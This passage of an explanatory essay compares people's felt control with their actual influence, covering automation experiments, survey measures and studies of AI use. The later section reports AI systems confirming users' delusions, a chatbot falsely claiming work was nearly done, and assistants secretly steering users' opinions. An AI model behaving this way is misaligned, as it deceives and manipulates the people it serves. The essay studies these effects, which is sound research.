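Other experiments found that people feel less in control as a machine takes over. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervise a simulated aircraft and change its heading when another plane blocked its path. There were four levels of automation:

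| Chooses the new heading | Enters it | Presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person |
| Computer | Person | Person |
| Computer | Computer | Person |
| Computer | Computer | Computer |

After nine trials at each level, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell with every step towards full automation. Participants also estimated the time between the command and a message reporting whether it had worked. The more the computer did, the longer the interval seemed, which Berberian and colleagues interpreted as weaker intentional binding and a weaker sense of agency. At the shortest interval, three quarters of a second, automation made no significant difference to the estimates.

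The two measures were strongly correlated within each person, with an average correlation of −0.84 (longer estimates went with lower ratings). But each correlation used only four points, one for each level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will be strongly correlated. The ratings may also reflect knowledge more than feeling, because participants could see which steps the computer had taken and could have answered correctly just by counting their own steps.

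A more recent cursor experiment found an even closer match between actual and perceived control. Suzuishi, Shinada and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, asked 23 adults to guide a cursor along a wavy path with a mouse. The participant determined 100%, 75% or 50% of the cursor's direction, and a recording of someone else's movements determined the rest. Ratings of control rose clearly with each increase in the participant's share, which accounted for 93% of the variation in ratings that remained after setting aside other influences (partial eta squared = 0.93).

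Slowing the cursor had little effect on how much control participants felt, so they weren't simply rating how fast they progressed. But participants with full control of the cursor's direction did feel less in control when it moved at a quarter of its normal speed. The recorded movements had nothing to do with the task and pushed the cursor off course, so having less control also made it harder to follow the path. The experiment therefore couldn't show how much control people would report if they had less of it but did better. It was mainly about illusions of physical resistance.

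### What reconciles the results

The most important difference between these experiments is whether the machine served the person's goal. In the dot and joystick tasks it did, so success rose as control fell, and ratings could follow success. In the 2026 cursor task, the added movements made the task harder, so people would have given lower ratings when their share fell, whether they judged by success or by control.

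Having a goal also seems to change the evidence people use to judge their control. In the 2016 study, students steered the dot while holding either three or seven digits in memory. Holding seven digits instead of three lowered their control ratings from 5.87 to 5.49 when they could move the dot wherever they liked, but made no significant difference when they had to steer it into a square. Wen and colleagues concluded that comparing actions with their effects takes attention, while judging by success is probably automatic. Average ratings were lower with the square than without it, perhaps because students could see themselves missing.

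A machine's contribution is harder to identify when a person acts continuously. Someone steering a dot makes many small corrections and can't easily match each one to a movement on the screen. In the flight task, by contrast, people gave one command at a time and got one result, and the computer took over whole steps they would otherwise have done themselves.

Delay has a similar effect, but it isn't essential. The joystick experiments added no delay, and a modest amount of help still raised ratings. In both the delayed-dot and joystick experiments, participants couldn't see what would have happened without the computer. When the joystick's automation reached 95%, the difference between their steering and the cursor's movement probably became too large to overlook.

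When people don't notice help, they see no cause for the result other than themselves, which meets Wegner's exclusivity condition. But telling them about the help may not correct their sense of control. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) in which assistance raised the sense of agency even though participants knew about it. Nakashima and Kumada's participants also knew that the computer controlled some trials. In the flight task, by contrast, people could see exactly which steps the computer had taken. Knowing what the machine did on a particular occasion may therefore matter more than knowing that it sometimes helps.

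No single experiment has varied all these conditions, so this explanation relies on comparing different tasks, rating scales and small groups of people. Still, it suggests that there is no fixed level of automation at which people stop feeling in control. Ueda and colleagues suggest that a tanker's operator might still feel in control with more than 90% automation, because the ship takes so long to respond that the operator can't easily predict the result of each command.

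## What survey questions about control measure

In experiments on machine help, people rate their control over one thing, such as a cursor, moments after trying to move it. Survey questions are much broader, covering a person's life, job or government. Respondents have to decide which actions and outcomes to consider and over what period, as an analyst does before computing empowerment. Two people's answers can therefore differ because one has more control, or because they considered different actions, outcomes or periods.

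### Five instruments

The psychologist Julian Rotter's locus of control scale, published in 1966, measures whether people generally believe that outcomes depend on their own behaviour (internal) or on luck, fate and powerful others (external). Respondents read 29 pairs of statements and choose the one they agree with more in each pair. Six pairs are unscored filler, and the score is the number of external choices in the other 23. Many of the statements concern people in general. For example, a person who has lost the right to vote could sincerely choose the statement that the average citizen can influence government over the statement that a powerful few run the world.

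The mastery scale that Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler published in 1978 has seven statements about respondents' own lives, for example that they have little control over what happens to them, or that they can do almost anything they are determined to do. Totals run from 7 to 28 in the usual four-point version. The statements mention problems, important things and the future without specifying them, so respondents think of whatever matters to them.

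The World Values Survey, which has run in dozens of countries since 1981, uses a single question. People rate from 1 to 10 how much freedom of choice and control they have over the way their lives turn out, although the labels at the two ends of the scale mention only choice. People can have many choices but little control. Empowerment is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of available actions, but it can be far lower. For example, a shopper choosing among eight brands of identical flour has 3 bits of choice, but zero empowerment over how the bread tastes because every brand gives the same result.

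Political scientists divide political efficacy into two beliefs that resemble Skinner's competence and contingency. Internal efficacy is confidence in one's own ability to take part in politics, and external efficacy is the belief that government responds when people take part. Questions about external efficacy usually refer to "people like you", so they are about a group.

The newest of the five is the Sense of Agency Scale, which Tapal, Oren and colleagues designed to measure people's general belief that they control their own minds, bodies and immediate surroundings (*The Sense of Agency Scale*, 2017). Respondents rate 13 statements from 1 to 7. Some express agency ("I am in full control of what I do") and others express a lack of it, such as feeling like a remote-controlled robot. The two groups form separate subscales.

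| Instrument | Actions covered | Outcomes covered | Closest calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotter's locus of control | Effort and skill, often other people's | Success, respect, politics | Average ΔP for a typical person across many areas of life |
| Pearlin mastery scale | Anything the respondent could do | Their own problems and future | Chance of attaining each of their goals, as in Heitzig and Potham's measure |
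| World Values Survey item | All of a person's choices | The course of their life | Capacity from choices to life outcomes over decades |
| External political efficacy | Political activity by "people like me" | What government does | Capacity from a group's joint actions to policy |
| Sense of Agency Scale | Decisions and movements | Movements and their immediate effects | Capacity from decisions to movements and nearby effects over seconds |

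The matches in the last column are approximate. For instance, the Sense of Agency Scale includes the statement that the outcomes of one's actions are generally surprising. Disagreeing with it means only that outcomes are predictable, and a prisoner whose days are all alike would rarely be surprised, whatever they did.

Scores on one instrument are also a poor guide to scores on another. Tapal and colleagues gave several questionnaires to 408 Israeli adults. An external locus of control correlated at −0.35 with the positive agency subscale and 0.33 with the negative one, so each pair of scores shared only about 12% of their variation. The researchers considered these weak correlations a success because they wanted to separate the feeling of causing one's own actions from the belief that one gets the results one wants. Positive agency correlated more strongly with belief in free will (0.49),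 so some of the score may reflect a view of human beings in general. The two subscales correlated at only −0.38 with each other, so someone who strongly endorses being in control may also report moments of feeling like a robot.

Researchers can easily ask such questions where there is no actual control to compare the answers with. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, adapted six of them to household robots and asked 21 people to imagine using four kinds. On a five-point scale, ratings were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acted alone on the user's own program than for one the user steered, and 2.0 points lower for one that an outside operator steered. The ratings therefore depended more on who was in charge than on whether the robot acted by itself. Because nobody used a robot, they show only how people expect to feel.

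### A say in government and control over AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, ran its latest trust survey in 2025. On average across 33 member countries, 31% of people were confident that their political system lets people like them have a say in what government does, and 52% were not, according to the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026). Switzerland, at 65%, was the only country where more than half were confident. The average share who were confident had risen by about one percentage point since 2023. Four in ten were confident in their own ability to take part in politics.

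In the same survey, 68% thought that voting in elections had a moderate or significant influence on government. The OECD calls this a contradiction and concludes that voting is no longer enough for people to feel heard. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The 68% consists of 40% who chose "significant" and 28% who chose "moderate". The 31% includes only people who answered 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, so someone who thought they had a moderate say and answered 5 would not count. If we count only the 40% who chose "significant", the gap shrinks from 37 points to 9.

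Both answers can also be accurate. An election with four possible winners gives the whole electorate at most 2 bits of influence every few years, while governments make thousands of decisions in between. People were less hopeful about influencing those decisions. 39% thought that taking part in a public consultation had a moderate or significant influence, and 32% thought the government would be likely to adopt the opinions expressed in one. When asked what stops people like them from having a say, 40% chose the answer that elected officials don't care what they want.

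None of these figures measures how often consultations change policy. A pessimistic answer might come from someone who made a proposal that officials ignored, or from someone who has never made one. Only 8% of respondents had taken part in a consultation in the previous year.

Questions about AI usually concern a different kind of control. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that in a 2025 survey, a majority of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. The Verge Today's *Pew research Americans want AI out of their personal lives* gives the figure as 57% and reports that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their daily lives. The outcome here is whether AI is used, and the relevant actions are accepting or refusing it. A bank customer who can't stop the bank using AI to assess loans has no control in this sense, even if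 a chatbot helps them write a successful appeal.

Answers about those other kinds of influence can be quite different. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February 2026, 30% of American adults thought using chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought it hurt. Yet 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. A person could feel more capable at work, powerless to avoid AI and doubtful that politicians will control it, and no single question about "control and AI" would record all three.

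### What moves an answer besides control

People judge how much control they have by different standards. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. The Indian state of Kerala has the country's longest life expectancy but also its highest rate of self-reported illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is poor, report very little. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. People who expect good health, and see doctors who name their complaints, have more to report. Similarly, citizens used to responsive officials might complain about a delay that others would consider normal.

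The comparison group can change within one country too. A clerk who compares their freedom at work with a factory worker's may rate it 8 out of 10, and then 5 after meeting a colleague who sets their own hours. The clerk's job, and any empowerment figure computed from it, would be the same both times.

Adaptation changes what people want. Someone who has had few options for years may stop wanting the ones they lack, or stop noticing that they lack them. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences shaped this way adaptive preferences, and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. A woman who has never expected to choose where she lives might report having full control because she gets everything she asks for. Her usable control over those things is high, and her answer may be true of them. But her empowerment is low, because she would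 not get a different home if she came to want one.

People can also feel heard when their opinions have no effect. In an experiment that Lind, Kanfer and Earley published in 1990, an experimenter set a goal for students to work towards. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the goal, some only afterwards, and others not at all. An opinion given afterwards could not change the goal, so its capacity over that decision was zero. Students who spoke only afterwards still judged the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, although less fair than those who spoke beforehand.

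Because fairness and control are different, the experiment doesn't show that people mistake one for the other. But "having a say" can mean either speaking or affecting the result, and survey answers don't show which meaning a respondent had in mind. A government might raise its score by holding more consultations, even if it ignored them all.

Trust in government may also influence answers. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports a gap in trust of 47 percentage points between people who feel they have a say and those who don't. Having influence may lead people to trust a government, but people who already like the government, perhaps because their party won, may also be more likely to say that it listens.

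Finally, people use scales differently. Some tend to agree with any statement, and some prefer the extreme answers. Even careful respondents may disagree about how much influence amounts to "some say". King and colleagues compare this to asking people whether they are young, middle-aged or elderly instead of asking their age. A 45-year-old might choose "elderly" where life expectancy is low and "middle-aged" where it is high. Researchers who knew only the answers could conclude that the younger of two populations was the older one.

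### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues' remedy is to have respondents rate a few invented people on the same scale as themselves. The descriptions of these people are called anchoring vignettes. In their set on political influence, all five people lack clean drinking water:

- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win.
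- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties.
- Jane could vote for an opposition party that has made the same promise, but the government is certain to win.
- Toshiro's local leaders could act, but have put industrial development first.
- Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

Respondents rate how much say each person has in getting the government to address issues that interest that person, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and answer the same question about themselves. Moses's situation is the same for every respondent, so if one thinks he has no say and another thinks he has some, they are using the scale differently.

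The simplest correction replaces each person's answer with their place among the vignettes. Five vignettes give 11 possible places: below Moses, level with Moses, between Moses and Toshiro, and so on up to above Alison. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent who rates themselves 3 and Moses 4 goes into the lowest place. Another who rates themselves 2, Moses 1 and Toshiro 3 goes into the third place, and so ranks above the first respondent despite giving a lower self-rating.

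In 2002, King and colleagues tried this on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexican voters had recently removed a long-ruling party in an election that observers considered fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses, and after the correction, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

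A statistical version of the method gives the size of the reversal. It assumes that each person has a position on a continuous scale of influence, and a set of thresholds at which they switch from one answer to the next. The vignettes make it possible to estimate the thresholds separately:

| Difference between China and Mexico | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, assuming everyone has the same thresholds | +0.670 | 0.082 |
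| Influence, after correcting for different thresholds | −0.364 | 0.090 |
| Threshold between "no say" and "little say" | −1.059 | 0.059 |

The unit is the standard deviation of perceived influence among people of the same country, age, sex and education. Before the correction, the average Chinese respondent seemed to have more say than about 75% of comparable Mexicans. After it, the figure was about 36%. The bottom row shows why. Chinese respondents were on average 0.364 lower on the scale than Mexicans, but their threshold for claiming at least a little say was 1.059 lower. They were therefore about 0.70 further above their own threshold than Mexicans were above theirs, which is close to the misleading difference in the top row.

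No independent measure of political influence was available, so King and colleagues judged the result by what they knew of the two countries. For eyesight, they could check answers against a standard eye chart, which showed that people in China saw worse on average than people in Slovakia. Respondents' uncorrected answers about recognising someone across a road showed almost no difference between the countries (0.013, with a standard error of 0.053). Correcting the answers with vignettes gave a difference of 0.463, in the same direction as the eye chart.

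The method assumes that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the invented characters, and that they all understand the characters' situations in the same way. King and colleagues point out that someone who feels inferior to the characters might hold themselves to a higher standard before claiming "a lot of say", and that some readers might think of personal connections where the text is about elections.

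The statistical model also assumes that people perceive their own influence correctly on average, apart from random error, and this assumption matters more for measuring actual control. Vignettes can therefore correct for how people use the words "some say" but not for a shared illusion of control. If empty consultations convinced everyone in a country that their petitions worked, citizens would rate their own influence as equal to Imelda's, and the correction would not remove this error.

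### Checks at work

To find out whether people are mistaken about their control, researchers need to compare their answers with a measure from another source. Most research on job stress relies on workers' own reports, although supervisors and colleagues can also observe how much freedom a worker has. *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* reviews 26 studies published between 1994 and 2023. Sixteen of them used questionnaires or interviews, nine used job-exposure matrices, which give everyone in an occupation the same score, and one used information from managers or company records.

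In the Whitehall II study of London civil servants, Bosma and colleagues reported in 1997 that employees with little control over their work had a higher risk of heart disease, whether employees or personnel managers rated that control. A pessimistic employee might report both low control and more symptoms, but their mood shouldn't affect a manager's rating of the job. The result with managers' ratings is therefore good evidence that pessimistic reporting doesn't explain the whole link.

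It is weaker evidence that employees judged their control accurately. Two measures can both predict an illness without agreeing about individuals. If each had a correlation of 0.2 with later heart disease, they could still be uncorrelated with each other. The managers' ratings were also an imperfect standard, since a manager may know a job's formal duties but not how much freedom the employee has from day to day.

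Job-exposure matrices have a similar weakness. Seven of the nine in the review came from surveys, so each worker's score was an average of other workers' reports. Averaging removes the effect of one person's bad mood or unusual use of the scale, but not an error that most people in the occupation share. It also hides real differences between people with the same job title.

### Checks at home

Studies of women's control over household money go further, because researchers can observe real choices. The usual survey question is whether the wife, the husband or both decide about things like food or schooling. Almås, Armand and colleagues (2016) note in *Measuring and Changing Control* that the answer is often "both". Of the 768 Macedonian women they studied, 96% said they took part in decisions about extra money and 92% said their husbands did. If every woman named at least one of the two, then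 88% answered "both", 8% named only themselves and 4% named only their husbands. With that split, an answer carries at most 0.64 bits of information about who has control, compared with 1.58 bits if the three answers were equally common.

Almås and colleagues offered each woman a series of choices between money for herself and a larger sum for her husband, such as 550 denars for her (about $10) or 600 for him. A computer adjusted her amount to find roughly where she had no preference between the two. A woman who would rather have 300 denars than let her husband receive 600 was giving up half the money to control the rest. The researchers paid out one choice for real, and the stakes were worth between 42% and 84% of an average household's daily spending. They reasoned that a woman who already has a strong say over the family's money doesn't need to give up much to receive it herself.

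A government programme that paid poor families whose children attended secondary school provided a test of this measure. In randomly chosen municipalities, the money went to mothers instead of household heads, who were usually men. Paying mothers raised the wife's share of the couple's income by about 20 percentage points and reduced the amount women would give up for control by 5.3% of the stake, with a standard error of 2.4. An index of the survey questions about decisions also rose by 0.112, but its standard error was 0.089.

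The choice with real money therefore detected an effect, and the survey did not. But the survey result is too imprecise to show that the questions missed a real change. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.29. The published version, *Measuring and Changing Control* (Armand, Almas and colleagues, 2018), also concludes that offering the transfer to women strengthened their measured empowerment.

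The women also answered hypothetical versions of the choices, with sums ten times as large and no payment. Their real and hypothetical answers correlated at about 0.62. A well-designed survey question can therefore reproduce much of what a choice with real money shows, although each woman gave both sets of answers in one session.

Willingness to pay is itself hard to interpret, as *Experimental measures of intra-household resource control* (Ambler, Jones and Recalde, 2023) explains. A woman who would give up nothing may already have full control, may want the same things as her husband, or may have so little power that he would take the money anyway. About 35% of the Macedonian women would give up money to have their husbands receive it. In a study in rural northern India, about 60% would do so, apparently because of strong norms that husbands manage money or because they feared their husbands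 would find out.

Ambler and colleagues ran their own comparison with 3,387 couples in Ghana and Uganda. Each spouse chose which of them should receive a sum of money, then whether to switch if the other would get 50% more. Each also privately divided another sum between the two of them before the couple divided it together. The difference between a woman's private division and the joint one measures her influence over a real decision. Women had less influence than men over the joint division and paid more to control money.

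In Uganda, women who kept more for themselves in private, or paid more for control, scored lower on survey measures of empowerment. In Ghana, these choices were not systematically related to the survey scores. Ambler and colleagues suggest this was partly because the Ghanaian couples, most of whom were subsistence farmers, had less experience with money. Among Ghanaians with more education and some savings, the results looked more like Uganda's. Timing may also have contributed, since couples in Uganda made the choices and answered the survey during the same visit, while in Ghana the survey came one to three months earlier.

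Long interviews are another possible standard for judging survey questions. Jayachandran, Biradavolu and Cooper (2021), in *Using Machine Learning and Qualitative Interviews*, interviewed 209 women in the Indian state of Haryana and scored each woman's agency from what she said. The women also answered a large set of survey questions, and algorithms selected the five that best predicted the interview scores. The paper reports that an index of these five correlated with the interview scores as strongly as an index of all the questions. Ambler and colleagues report that choices about real money predicted the interview scores much less well.

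That ranking depends on treating the interviews as correct. An interviewer can clear up misunderstandings, ask for examples and notice when "we decide together" means that the husband decides and the wife agrees. But the interview still relies on the same woman's account. If she has adapted to having few options, or is afraid to criticise her husband, the interview and the survey may agree closely while both overstating her control.

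### Comparing answers with computed empowerment

No published study appears to have asked people one of these survey questions and also computed their empowerment over the matters it covers. The closest work uses small tasks. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes earlier experiments in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration, and performed better when their empowerment was high. However, people can be frustrated by a task they know they control, so frustration is not a direct measure of perceived control.

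Other experiments compare ratings with a known amount of control, without converting it into bits. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), two people shared a virtual body whose movements were a weighted average of their own. Each person's share was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The correlation between share and felt control was about 0.91 when people moved freely, 0.86 when they followed a path and 0.81 when they reached for a target. Ratings can therefore follow actual control closely when people compare several levels of it within an hour and can feel every movement, but people answering a survey about government can do neither.

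In *The Influence of Decoding Accuracy on Perceived Control* (2014), participants tried to steer a ball to a target through a simulated brain–computer interface. The researchers set how accurately the ball followed participants' intentions, with 50% as chance. Participants reported some control in about 18% of trials at chance level and in more than half once accuracy passed 65%, but their reports rose very little above 75%. Treating each movement as a choice between two directions gives a rough capacity of 0.07 bits per movement at 65% accuracy, 0.19 at 75% and 1 at 100%. Reports of control had therefore nearly stopped rising at about a fifth of the maximum capacity.

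The participants may still have judged well. With many movements in a trial, 75% accuracy may be enough to reach the target nearly every time, and someone interested only in the target would gain little from further accuracy. But participants rarely reported control when they missed the target, even at 80% accuracy. So how felt control relates to bits depends on which outcome people have in mind and whether they have just succeeded, and we don't know either when they answer a survey question about life or government.

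## How AI can raise felt control while influence falls

An AI system can leave people feeling more in control while reducing their influence. It can give advice that replaces their judgment, make them feel more capable than they have become, change their opinions as they write, or offer them settings that do very little. Evidence supports parts of each pattern, but researchers have rarely measured felt control and actual influence in the same people.

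### Advice that replaces judgment

Someone who follows an AI's advice still sends the message or resigns themselves, so the decision can feel like their own. Their empowerment score also stays the same, because it measures capacity, which doesn't depend on what shaped a choice. But their own beliefs and values can play a smaller part in the decision.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI could convince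 them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

A transcript seldom shows a person's real values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. One Claude model filtered out conversations where the effects were unlikely, such as technical help. A more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for beliefs, values and actions. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

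| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

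The severe rates come from a summary by Anthropic. The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, which were much more common. About 7,200 conversations had at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, and roughly a tenth of these contained signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory. About 13,200 had at least moderate potential to distort actions, and about 2% of these contained such signs. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and appeared in less than 1% of those about software development.

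Sharma and colleagues relied on signs in what users typed. For example, some people sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Someone who regretted a message but never returned would not be counted, so the researchers think their counts are probably too low. But the classifier also makes mistakes, and nobody asked the users whether its labels were correct.

The researchers analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually gone against their own values. The method partly explains this drop, because expressions of regret counted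 as signs. Among users who had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average, as we would expect if they didn't know it was false.

An AI system trained on these ratings might learn to give more verdicts and ready-made scripts to earn a thumbs up. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such responses. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often responses were disempowering.

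A thumbs up, however, shows that a user approved of a conversation, not that they felt in control. Some users in the most worrying conversations told Claude "I can't think for myself" or "you know better than me", and would probably have rated their control as low. They may have approved of the conversation because it relieved them of a decision. The potential for disempowerment also doesn't show that a user lost influence. A shy person who asks for help with a difficult message may send one that expresses what they mean better than they could have alone. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else is not in itself disempowering.

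In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) used diaries, interviews and chat transcripts to study 24 people who regularly turned to AI for emotional support. Participants trusted the AI partly because they were aware of their control over the conversation. But a person can steer or end a conversation without gaining any more control over the problem they came to discuss.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a known bias and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of trials where it agreed. If someone was equally likely to give either answer at first, these rates would give the AI about 0.08 bits of influence over their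 final answer. This figure doesn't measure how much control participants felt.

### Feeling more capable

Beacock and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or a research firm, give the most detailed account of how daily use of a chatbot affects felt control. Their 51 participants recorded video diaries and then were interviewed for about two hours at home or at work in 2025. The researchers sorted the gains people described into five kinds. The examples in the table come from the interviews, and the last column lists what an independent check might look for.

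| Kind of agency | Example of a felt gain | Evidence of a real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental (completing tasks) | Identifying a part needed to fix a door | The door works |
| Cognitive (thinking clearly) | Organising ideas about philosophy | Better arguments, with and without the chatbot |
| Affective (managing emotions) | Calming down enough to think straight | Decisions the person still endorses later |
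| Relational (dealing with people) | Using an interviewer's personality profile to prepare | More job offers than similar applicants get |
| Structural (navigating or shaping institutions) | Learning enough about autism to judge a clinician's expertise | Better support for the child |

People described fewer structural gains than other kinds of gains, and most of the structural ones involved finding a way through an institution rather than changing it. A parent who can judge a clinician's expertise may get better care for their child without gaining any influence over which services the health system offers.

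The study did not measure whether any of the gains were real. Participants credited AI with a pay rise, the dismissal of an abusive manager and the end of a bad relationship, but the researchers could not know what would have happened without it. In each country, four participants also gave an interview together with a friend or relative. This helped the researchers check participants' descriptions of their behaviour against what others had seen, but did not check the results of that behaviour.

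Some stories suggest that a feeling of capability can survive evidence against it. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver, and she had to make the presentation herself. She continued to use it, and estimated that AI had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%. Both her continued use and her estimate may be reasonable, because she also said that AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, which could easily matter more to her than one failed task.

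Gains in felt control also varied with people's circumstances. Those with unstable lives and little support used chatbots for more purposes and reported the largest gains. Isaac, a young man in Singapore who already felt in control of his career, friendships and health, reported none, although he used AI often. People who lacked confidence in their own judgment had a more mixed experience. Lila, in the United States, believed that whatever ChatGPT produced was better than her own work, so she repeatedly revised work emails with it, wasted time and then blamed herself.

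A chatbot may also help people do more while they use it but leave them less able to work without it. Travis, another American, was relieved when AI helped him analyse data, but he worried about losing his mental agility after he was tempted to ask it for a simple sum. Beacock and colleagues suggest that some gains may be real in the short term but weaken people's abilities later. To find out, researchers would need to test people over time, both with and without AI.

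### Writing help that changes the writer's opinion

Writers who use autocomplete can reject or edit any suggestion, so they can still produce any text they like. Their empowerment over the text therefore does not fall, but the suggestions can change what they want to say.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and were also more likely to say they held the same opinion.

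*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and their colleagues have since run, with 2,582 people in total. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose autocomplete favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without AI help. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect, so the arguments don't fully explain the change. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who didn't accept a single suggested word.

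In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about one of four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not shift. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and explained it to others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

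Most people who had seen biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced their thinking. These experiments therefore come close to measuring both felt control and actual influence in the same people, although denying an AI's influence is not quite the same as reporting one's own control. The average shift of half a point also doesn't show that everyone who denied being influenced was wrong, because a quarter of them could have moved two points while the rest didn't move. The researchers didn't test whether the change lasted for weeks or months.

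For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing session with a biased AI assistant, replaying the session on screen to help them remember it. Participants felt in control because they could always reject, edit or delete a suggestion. One admitted moving away from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because the text could always be changed back. Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Both could reject the AI's ideas but did not choose which ones it offered.

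The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took an average of about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, their odds of writing about it were about four times as high, and their odds of writing about it in their own words, excluding accepted text, were 1.65 times as high.

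Some of that link may run in the opposite direction. Autocomplete continues what a writer has begun, so someone who starts a sentence about addiction is likely to see suggestions about addiction. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the topics people already had in mind can't explain why users of the critical assistant wrote more about harms and users of the positive one wrote more about benefits. The logs don't show how much control those writers felt, and the 19 interviews were with other people.

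One kind of influence that could fall is how much a writer's initial opinion shapes the essay. Suppose half of a group of writers start with a favourable view of social media and half with an unfavourable one, and 90% of each half write an essay that matches their view. The essay then carries 0.53 bits of information about its writer's initial opinion. Now suppose that an AI assistant whose suggestions favour social media leads 95% of the first half and 40% of the second to write a favourable essay. The figure drops to 0.28 bits, even though every writer could have rejected every suggestion.

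Learning about an AI's aims can also change how people feel about its influence. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with Day, a companion chatbot that followed conversational strategies they didn't know about. When the researchers later revealed these strategies, some participants felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted, as if they had been puppets. The reveal could change only how participants judged the influence Day had already had.

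### Settings that do little

Social media feeds often have settings, such as buttons and sliders, for changing what they show. In a 2018 paper on the placebo effects of control settings, Kristen Vaccaro and her colleagues tested a feed whose settings worked for some people and acted at random for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

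A setting that acts at random has zero capacity. Users find this hard to notice because, like participants in the assisted-cursor experiments, they can't compare what they get with what they would otherwise have had. However, satisfaction with a feed, like a thumbs up, is not a rating of control. People may like having settings because they see them as a sign that the company cares what users want.

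Researchers audit real recommendation systems with sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) develops a way to do this in TikTok's mobile app, whereas earlier audits had mainly used the website. Users had complained that TikTok kept showing them similar videos, including potentially harmful ones, after they pressed "Not Interested". The paper cautions that even when an audit detects a change after someone uses a control, the change may be less than users expect.

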